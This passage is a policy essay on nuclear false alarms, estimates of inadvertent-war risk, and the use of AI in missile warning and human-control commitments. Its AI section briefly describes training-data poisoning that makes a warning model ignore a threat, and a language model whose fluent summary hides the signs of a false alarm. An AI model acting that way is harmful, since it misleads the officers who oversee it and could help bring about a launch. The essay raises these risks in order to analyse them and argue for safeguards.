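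With three successes in three trials, the failure rate could be as high as 63 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, because people who succeed only 37 percent of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05). Someone who knew only the three famous episodes could therefore not rule out that people fail more often than they succeed. For 147 successes in 147 trials, the number of possible threats in 1979 and the first half of 1980, the limit falls to about 2 percent.

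The larger number is right only if the 147 conferences tested the same ability, and many of them probably did not. After the real Soviet launches of 15 March 1980, Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected missiles, and the officers had to work out where they were going. That takes a different ability from disbelieving a computer that reports 2,020 missiles when there are none.

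Only a handful of cases test whether people can reject a convincing false report of a large attack. The largest American ones are the Greenland radar's warning in 1960, the November 1979 test data and the June 1980 alerts. These weren't fully independent, because the officers who dealt with the 6 June alert had seen the same fault three days earlier. The September 1983 alarm was smaller and happened in a different country with different equipment.

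The record for alarms during a crisis is even shorter and less encouraging. In October 1962, the Moorestown operators believed that a missile was about to hit Tampa, and a recheck of the data seemed to confirm it. They did not reject the alarm before the supposed impact, so the case was a success only in the sense that nobody retaliated, and human doubt had little to do with that.

The count of successes in the peacetime alarms also depends on how success is defined. Nobody launched a missile in November 1979 or June 1980, so the record is perfect for preventing irreversible steps. It is much weaker for preventing every unnecessary step, because fighters and two command aircraft took off, at least one of them after NORAD had declared the alarm false.

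It is reasonable to count all 147 conferences when making the broader claim that the American warning system as a whole did not let false alarms turn into war. But the sensors, the conference procedures and duty officers' lack of authority to launch also contributed to that result. Even this count is less reassuring than it looks, because the system handled about 98 possible threats a year, and a 2 percent failure rate would mean about two failures a year.

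Counting more alarms from the same period barely changes the highest plausible number of failures per year, which depends almost entirely on how many years have passed without one. Barrett and colleagues calculated this limit for inadvertent nuclear war, in which a country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The 37 years without such a war between 1975 and 2012 are consistent with a chance of up to 8 percent a year. Fifty years would lower that limit only to about 6 percent. The true chance may be far lower, but a record of this length cannot show that by itself.

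None of these counts includes a real nuclear attack, so they cannot be used to estimate how often operators would recognise one.

### Secret files and memorable stories

The known cases may be unrepresentative because some outcomes are more likely than others to be recorded or survived. Secrecy is the most obvious source of this selection effect. A third false alert in the spring of 1980, on 28 May, became public only in 2012, when the National Security Archive published Brown's memo to Carter. Ten years later the archive published further records of American alarms between 1977 and 1980, including Odom's early-morning call about the supposed missile off Oregon. Those records came from President Carter's library, so historians know so much about his years in office partly because they can read his papers.

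The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of mishaps suggests that many incidents remain unknown because people wanted to avoid blame or protect their unit's reputation. Such silence would hide failures more often than successes. But secrecy also hides routine successes, because nobody has much reason to declassify a four-minute conference about a Soviet test launch. It is therefore hard to tell whether the published record makes operators look better or worse than they were.

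Popular accounts cover even fewer cases. PBS describes four false alarms in which the superpowers supposedly prepared for nuclear war: November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. NORAD alone held 999 conferences about possible threats in the seven years for which figures exist. The four are reasonable choices for a short account because they were among the most serious known cases. But readers who know only these four will probably think that false warnings usually brought the world close to war and that someone with good instincts usually prevented it.

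The stories also tend to become simpler and more personal as writers retell them. In the popular versions, a technician loads the wrong tape, a 46-cent chip nearly starts a war, or Petrov refuses to tell Moscow. According to the better evidence, each episode involved more people and more equipment. Documentaries are also much less likely to cover an officer who follows the checklist, checks a second display and goes back to work.

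Writers chose the famous cases partly because someone doubted the machine, so doubt will seem important in them. Finding out how much doubt helps people reject false alarms would require comparing these cases with alarms that people doubted less, and the records of most of those are still secret.

### Would anyone be left to count the failures?

Another selection effect comes from survival. If a false alarm had started a war that killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so people looking back will always find no such war in their history, even if the risk was enormous. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 article. They argued that the historical record makes catastrophes that kill all observers look less likely than they are. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* collects several replies to the article.

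Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that nobody could discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record.

Suppose two worlds seem equally likely. In the safe world, false alarms never lead to war. In the dangerous world, there was a 50 percent chance that a false alarm would have killed everyone by now. Anyone alive to look back will find a peaceful record in either world, so the record seems to offer no way to tell the two worlds apart.

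But in the dangerous world there was only an even chance that anyone would still be alive to look. If people may count their own survival as evidence, they should now consider the safe world twice as likely as the dangerous one, just as they would if they treated the peaceful years as ordinary data. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can count their own survival as evidence. Ignoring it seems odd, because someone who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have noticed anything if he had died.

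The argument strictly applies only to events that leave no observers, so the problem is smaller for nuclear war than for the impact of a giant asteroid. A nuclear war in 1979 or 1983 would have killed a vast number of people, but there would probably have been survivors who knew about it. Near misses are even less affected, since everyone survives them. The absence of nuclear war is therefore real evidence about the risk, though the 8 percent limit that Barrett and colleagues calculated shows how weak it is.

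### What a near miss teaches

Each of these alarms got past some safeguards before another safeguard stopped it. Brown focused on the safeguard that worked and concluded that the system was sound, while Sagan focused on the ones that had failed. Because the same events can be read either way, close calls do little to settle whether the system was sound.

The risk of a mistaken launch is easier to judge by looking at the safeguards separately. Suppose an alarm must get past four safeguards to cause a launch, and each stops nine alarms out of ten. If they fail independently, one alarm in 10,000 gets through all four. Checking that figure directly would mean waiting for a war, but about one alarm in 100 should get past the first two safeguards, and anyone with the records could check that much sooner. If one in ten got past those two, the estimate for the whole system would be too optimistic,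 even though no alarm had ever caused a launch.

American records give a rough idea of how often alarms reached higher levels. In the seven years covered by NORAD's figures, six of 999 possible threats (about 0.6 percent) led to a threat assessment conference, and none went higher. This is fairly good evidence that the lower levels filtered out most alarms in peacetime. A president's decision, the last and most important step, has never been tested in a missile attack conference.

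Organisations do learn from near misses, but in these cases they mainly fixed what had just gone wrong. The National Security Archive notes that NORAD, which had launched interceptors in November 1979, launched none in June 1980. Engineers built a separate test centre and redesigned the messages in which a stray digit had registered as a missile. But SAC's instruction to start bomber engines on any indication of attack was still in force in June, and the Air Force changed it only after the controller had followed it twice.

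Sagan thinks the famous false alarms are typical. He regards them as "normal accidents", failures that will occasionally occur in any complex system because its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Even extra safeguards can cause new problems. The southern radar network of October 1962 was one such safeguard, and it produced several of the false warnings during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Luck or sound safeguards

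Blair mainly criticizes policy. He argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include launching under attack, because the United States no longer had to wait until an attack had clearly occurred before responding. Blair (2014) calls launch on warning an "accident-prone policy" and says that the Soviet Union copied it from the United States. Podvig disputes the claim about the Soviet Union, but Blair's general point does not depend on it: a country that requires less evidence before launching relies more on every warning being right.

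In a 2017 article on overconfidence about nuclear crises, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argued that leaders and scholars exaggerate how much control anyone had over past crises, and that some of those crises ended without nuclear use partly because of luck. If he is right, the fact that nuclear weapons were not used does not prove that the crises were managed well.

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, took the opposite view in the same year. He reviewed the best-known close calls and concluded that they were much less close than their reputation suggests. He thinks human caution and effective safeguards are enough to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven, a defence publication, similarly calls claims of a near miss at NORAD "greatly exaggerated". It relies on the report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, who wrote that the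 June 1980 alerts did not bring the United States close to war. But they also expected more false alerts and doubted whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed false data.

The two sides can both be right about different episodes. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers could check the false displays against sensors that had detected nothing, so the safeguards would probably have been enough even if the June numbers had been more believable. Luck mattered more in September 1983, when the clouds happened to produce five apparent missiles instead of hundreds, and on 28 October 1962, when there was no working check on the Moorestown report.

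Safeguards seem to explain most of the outcome when people had a second source of evidence and time to use it. Luck mattered more when either was missing. Tertrais's case for safeguards is therefore strong for the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, while Pelopidas's case for luck is the stronger one for 1962.

Neither side can cite a serious false alarm of a mass attack during a direct confrontation between nuclear powers, the case they disagree about most. RAND says people generally assume the risk is higher at such times, partly because leaders may be more inclined to launch when they already expect an attack. The Bayesian example shows that some of that inclination would be reasonable, which makes it harder to guard against.

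### Putting a number on the risk

Some researchers have tried to make up for the lack of cases by building models. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman explains the basic method, which engineers developed for things like nuclear power stations. Analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster that has never happened, estimate the chance of each step and combine the estimates. Hellman warns of significant difficulties in applying this method to nuclear deterrence.

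Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's conference counts in *Accidental Nuclear War* to model false alarms during a crisis. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. Under that policy, there would be about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack during a long crisis.

In their model, the danger comes from alarms that officers do not resolve before the time to launch runs out. If alarms take an average of *y* minutes to resolve and leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved is *e*^(−*w*/*y*). Barrett and colleagues later used the same approach, with a middle value of 3.5 minutes for *y*. Under launch on warning, their middle values for the time an American president would have are about 20 minutes for an attack by land-based missiles and a little over three for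 one by submarines. Only about one alarm in 300 would last longer than 20 minutes, but about 40 percent would last longer than the time available for a submarine attack. There were 255 possible threats in 1983, or about 21 every 30 days. If all the threats in a 30-day crisis that year had looked like submarine attacks, about eight would have remained unresolved when time ran out.

That result shows how dangerous short warning times could be, but it is too pessimistic as a forecast because it rests on the assumption that an unresolved alarm is a believable one. On 3 June 1980, NORAD did not formally declare the alarm false until about 28 minutes after it began, but the duty officers had stopped believing it long before. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey on similar grounds. They counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and, in her view,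 hardly considered how NORAD made decisions.

Marsh's estimate depends almost entirely on how much evidence the president requires before launching. She assumed one serious false alarm a year. If the president launched on each alarm from a single kind of sensor, an accidental war could come within about a year. If two kinds of sensor had to agree, two false alarms would need to overlap for long enough to carry out a launch, so the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Dividing the 525,600 minutes in a year by 27 gives one such coincidence every 19,467 years.

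The second figure is reliable only if false alarms are independent. If they were, and they occurred once a year, the chance of another within three and a half days would be about 1 percent. But the alert of 6 June 1980 came three and a half days after the one on 3 June, because the same equipment was still faulty and engineers were running it in the same configuration. If one false alarm in 1,000 had a cause that could produce false warnings from both kinds of sensor, or from the computer that combined their data, Marsh's 19,467 years would fall to fewer than 1,000. Dual phenomenology clearly reduces the risk a great deal, but nobody can know that the reduction is by a factor of nearly 20,000.

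Barrett and colleagues built a more complete model of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. It starts with a false alarm and estimates how likely officers are to escalate it to the leaders and how likely the leaders are to launch, with different assumptions for calm periods and crises. Because most of the model's inputs are uncertain, they ran it 10,000 times, each time drawing those inputs from ranges of possible values.

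| Assumption | Average yearly chance of inadvertent war | Median | Range covering 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm even in calm periods | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch on one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. In the second row, the highest value is 5,000 times the lowest. Much of this uncertainty comes from the chance that a leader would launch, for which there are hardly any data. For a crisis, the model treats every chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. For calm periods, it uses a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when a leader considered launching and did not. That case lowers the average only to about 33 percent.

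Podvig doubts that Yeltsin considered a launch in 1995. If he is right, the episode was less dangerous than most people believe, but removing it from the model would raise the assumed chance of a launch in calm periods from 33 to 50 percent. Barrett and colleagues point out that a lower rate of false alarms has a partly similar effect. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that officers stop them before they reach the leaders, so the assumed chance that the next one will get through is higher.

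The model also assumes that American false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still apply and that Russian procedures are roughly equivalent to American ones. Its comparisons are probably more useful than its totals. For example, keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cuts the median risk by about two-thirds, because leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm. That conclusion does not require knowing exactly how likely a leader is to launch.

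Other estimates are similar. Hellman put the chance that deterrence fails, from all causes, at around 1 percent a year. In *What Are the Odds*, Lundgren (2013) considered crises, accidents and conventional wars together and found that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years had been greater than 50 percent, or a little over 1 percent a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these figures cover different kinds of war and Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman.

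The absence of a nuclear war also does little to test these estimates. If the risk of one had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding it throughout Lundgren's 66 years would have been about 51 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been about 94 percent. The absence of war therefore favours the lower figure, but by less than two to one.

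## Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning since 2018

Cold War warning computers followed rules written by programmers. Since about 2018, military officers and researchers have debated whether to add artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns patterns from large sets of data, to warning systems. Such software could help detect a launch or judge whether it is an attack, without having the power to order a response.

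Nuclear-armed states rarely disclose details of their warning systems, which makes it hard to find out how much AI those systems already use, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 paper from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters in October 2026 that AI was creeping into early warning, intelligence gathering and reconnaissance. ETV Bharat's account of his remarks, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026), does not name any country's warning system.

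Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* lists some American uses of AI, including protecting nuclear facilities from cyberattacks, modelling conflicts and planning logistics, none of which is missile warning. The article, a weak source that partly relays a newspaper report, also says that no nuclear power has let AI decide to launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI could inform commanders faster but that a person must always make the decision.

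The United States has a practical reason to automate more of its warning system. It is putting many more infrared satellites into low orbits, where each passes over a launch site quickly, so software has to combine their observations into a single track. Ordinary software can do some of this work without AI. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that AI is entering the warning chain, but does not establish how much officers already depend on it.

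### Learning from imaginary attacks

Developers train a classifier by giving it many labelled examples and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Warning satellites have recorded thousands of real launches, but no country has carried out a nuclear missile attack, so examples of an attack have to come from a simulator.

RSIS warns that a system trained with so little real data may do well in simulations but badly in operation. It could miss a real attack that looks different from the simulated ones, or mistake a false alarm that looks very much like them for an attack. Given the data from the November 1979 alert, a model trained on simulations like the one that caused it might well have been more confident than the officers were that the attack was real.

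Training also affects what the model's percentages mean. Suppose developers use equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and the model then rates a new signal as 99 percent likely to be an attack. Because the numbers were equal, this rating means that an attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce such a signal. But if only one suspicious signal in 10,000 comes from an attack, the true chance that this one does is about 1 percent. In a crisis where one in ten does, it is about 92 percent. Developers could correct the figure if they knew how common attacks were, but nobody knows that.

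Testing has the same problem. If a system runs for *n* years without falsely reporting a mass attack, the highest plausible rate of such reports is about 3/*n* a year, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that a new model makes this error less than once a decade would take 30 years of operation without a false report, and engineers would probably change the model many times before then. They could simulate millions of years of operation instead, but the simulations, like the Greenland radar's confidence figure in 1960, would cover only errors that somebody had thought of.

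An enemy could also tamper with the training data. RSIS gives the example of a model secretly trained to ignore a specific threat. Such a model could miss an attack, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis.

### One answer from several sensors

In November 1979, operators identified a false warning by comparing NORAD's display with data straight from the sensors. A model that merges infrared and radar data into one probability could leave operators without that comparison.

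In a hypothetical case, infrared satellites record a signal that is 10,000 times as likely during an attack as at any other time. The radar, which detects 95 percent of attacks, shows nothing. Its silence is 20 times less likely during an attack, so the two readings together are still 500 times as likely during an attack as at any other time. If a crisis had already raised the chance of an attack to one in ten, the merged display would show a chance of about 98 percent. Under a strict rule of dual phenomenology, the same data would count as unconfirmed.

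The calculation is only as reliable as the figure of 10,000. If sunlight on clouds can produce the same signal in a way that nobody foresaw, the best clue that something is wrong is that the radar has detected nothing, and an officer shown only a single number would not see that clue.

Merging sensor data can reveal a real missile from two weak signals that officers would dismiss separately. Engineers could keep this advantage by giving officers both the merged estimate and a direct feed from each sensor that does not pass through the model. SAC's rule after June 1980 required a similar comparison. Officers would need time to look at both, and someone would have to be responsible for doing so.

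### A well-written false alarm

Language models could also write an explanation of the evidence for a duty officer or a president, but this is more speculative because the public statements on missile warning do not describe this use.

The false alarm of 3 June 1980 shows why it could matter. Officers distrusted the alarm partly because SAC's display jumped senselessly from submarine missiles to none and then to 2,020 ICBMs. A language model asked to summarise these numbers might suggest that submarines had fired first to destroy command posts and that the main attack had followed. Because a nuclear war could plausibly start that way, the summary would hide the erratic jumps that had made the officers suspicious.

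RSIS notes that people under pressure may rely too much on a model because its recommendations can seem more objective than human ones. Experiments on automation bias give some support to this worry. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions with help from an AI system and were more likely to accept its recommendations, correct or not, when it explained them. The tasks, such as judging the tone of reviews, were very different from missile warning, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

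Explanations could also help officers if the software had to list the evidence against an attack. A short statement that no radar had detected anything would have been useful in November 1979. But a model writing that statement could leave something out or get it wrong, so officers would still need to see the radar data.

### How AI could prevent false alarms

In many earlier false alarms, satellites, a falling rocket body or reflected sunlight were mistaken for missiles. Software that knew the positions of the sun, the moon and objects in orbit might have suggested the right explanation within seconds. It could also have matched the Norwegian rocket of 1995 to the notice Norway had sent a month earlier, if someone had entered the notice.

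Conventional programs can calculate where a satellite will be, so not all of this requires AI. AI would be most useful for messy signals, such as reflections from clouds, where it is hard to write a rule for every case. It could also flag signals unlike anything in its training data for a person to check.

Better classification would not have prevented the errors from the faulty circuit in June 1980. A model analysing the sensor data would have found no missiles, but the circuit would still have inserted false numbers into the messages that NORAD sent to SAC. AI might have helped only if it had compared SAC's incoming messages with the sensor data.

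The other possible benefit is resolving alarms faster. In the model that Barrett and colleagues used, about 40 percent of apparent submarine attacks would still be unresolved when a president had to decide. Halving the average time to resolve an alarm would square that fraction, reducing it to 16 percent. Even a modest improvement in speed could therefore prevent many alarms from reaching the president.

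But RSIS argues that AI's speed may shorten the time for deliberation and diplomacy. Both effects are possible, since a missile's flight time does not depend on how fast a computer analyses it. If the analysis takes two minutes less, the president could have two more minutes to think. Military planners could instead use those two minutes to make an earlier launch possible, which would leave the president with no extra time.

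At the UN in 2025, France, speaking also for the United States and Britain, complained that a proposed resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The complaint is reasonable for identification. AI is best justified as an additional check that can give officers a reason to reject an alarm, while the existing sensors and direct links remain in place.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

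In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed going much further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article on the military affairs website War on the Rocks. Both worked on nuclear education and research connected with the US Air Force.

Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detecting an attack and being hit. A president might soon have too little time to understand the warning, choose a response and send the order. An enemy that expected this might hope to destroy the American leadership before it could order retaliation. They therefore suggested that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, decide how to respond according to choices made beforehand, and direct the nuclear forces.

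They acknowledged that AI often fails. They also noted that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it over and over, but cannot practice nuclear war that way. This is the same training problem that affects warning systems, but here no person could correct the result.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was asked about the idea the following month. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. Luke O'Brien argued in a reply on War on the Rocks that the United States should not pursue a dead hand.

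A serious objection to such a system is the reliability it would need. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that faults produce two false displays of a mass attack each year. To keep the yearly chance of a mistaken launch below one in 10,000, the system could mistake no more than one false display in 20,000 for a real attack. Showing this in operation would take about 60,000 false displays without a mistake, or 30,000 years at two a year. A human officer's reliability is no easier to measure, but officers at NORAD could not launch anything, so their mistakes could lead to a launch only if other people failed to catch them.

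The proposal also gives too little weight to other ways of surviving a surprise attack. Missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, and a president can delegate authority or be succeeded. An enemy who destroyed Washington in five minutes would still have to expect retaliation later. Automation might strengthen that expectation, but it could also frighten an adversary who thought the system might make a mistake.

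A more cautious version would work like the Soviet Perimeter system and wait for nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with leaders. Detecting these needs little AI, and the system would not have to decide within seconds. The case for AI is strongest if the system responds to warning data before anything has exploded, which is when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

### Promises of human control

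Governments' promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons cover different things. Britain's June 2022 defence AI strategy said that the country would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That rules out giving the final decision to a machine, but it does not specify how the warning should reach the prime minister.

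In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States made a broader commitment in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" should include missile warning, because a report of an attack is the most important information a president would receive. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used similar language about the president's decisions. But none of these commitments requires officers to have an independent sensor feed, so an officer who merely approved a model's conclusion might count as involved.

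In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make the same kind of declaration, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. That November, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not mention the information behind that decision, so both countries could comply with the statement while leaving the assessment of an attack entirely to a machine.

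American legislation also deals mostly with launching nuclear weapons. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill, would have banned federal spending on autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons or choose their targets without meaningful human control. Congress did not enact it as a separate law, but in the defence authorisation act of December 2024 it adopted a weaker policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The statement mentions how weapons work, the validation of orders and the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision, but not missile warning.

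The UN's broadest text is General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The resolution does not mention early warning by name, but it covers warning under RSIS's definition of these systems, which includes "situational awareness". However, the Assembly did not define control or oversight, and it asked more specifically that AI not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.

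| Text | What people must control | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, 2022 | The country's nuclear weapons, politically | Not clearly |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Yes, on a natural reading |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act, 2024 | Nuclear safeguards and the execution of a president's decision | Not explicitly |
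| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Probably, but not by name |

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

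States could vote against the resolution and still support human control. Britain, France and the United States repeated their 2022 promise when they explained why they could not support the text. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first, and Pakistan objected that the text overlooked differences in how countries manage their systems. The United States also objected more broadly to UN rules on military AI, warning of "a global governance regime" for the technology when it explained its vote against a separate resolution (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

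The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico, which proposed it, assured other countries that it created no new process or mechanism, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). So nobody can use it to inspect a warning system, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026.

Progress in 2026 was slow. UN members held their first UN-sponsored exchange on military AI in Geneva in June, but it was informal and covered the whole field (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In October, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, a statement that again covers launch but not warning (The Tribune,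 *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*).

Before the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Pravda.Ru relayed a report that their governments were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) quotes the leaders on preventing nuclear war but reports no such agreement. An agreement in those terms would have covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the US–China statement did, but not early warning.

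### Doubting data and refusing orders

Writers often cite Petrov when they argue against handing military decisions to machines. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, opened his 2018 book *Army of None* with the September 1983 alarm and asked what a machine would have done in Petrov's place. This use of the case is reasonable because Petrov's job was to assess a warning.

Other arguments are about obedience. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch warned that a dictator could use robots against civilians without fearing that his troops would turn on him. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to shoot protesters or help with a coup, and a government that replaced them with obedient machines would no longer need their cooperation. Petrov can seem like an example of the people such a government would lose.

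But nobody ordered Petrov to fire, and he had no missiles to launch. He looks disobedient mainly in the popular but doubtful version of the story, in which he refuses to pass the alarm to Moscow.

No president ordered the American officers to launch in 1979 or 1980, so they did not refuse to launch either. The June 1980 alerts are better evidence of obedience, because SAC's controller and the bomber crews followed their instructions on both days.

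These two kinds of resistance involve different judgments. An officer who doubts a warning is unsure whether an attack is happening, and would presumably follow orders if it were. A soldier who refuses to shoot protesters may have no doubt about the facts and refuse because the order is wrong. A machine could be good at one and useless at the other. For instance, engineers could program it to treat a report of only five missiles as suspect, and it would still carry out any order that came with the right code.

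There is one disputed case of a missile crew refusing an order to launch. John Bordne, a US Air Force veteran, said that his crew on Okinawa received launch orders by mistake during the Cuban missile crisis and that their captain, William Bassett, stopped the launch. Other veterans deny that it happened. Even in Bordne's account, Bassett questioned whether the order was genuine, partly because the official alert level was too low for a launch.

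The military also tries to remove people who might refuse. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

The nuclear false alarms did not test whether a person who is willing to contradict a computer and risk a reprimand may also be more willing to refuse an unlawful order, though this is plausible. Cases in which soldiers understood an order and rejected it are much better evidence. In May 1989, for example, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The Chinese authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders led the troops in.
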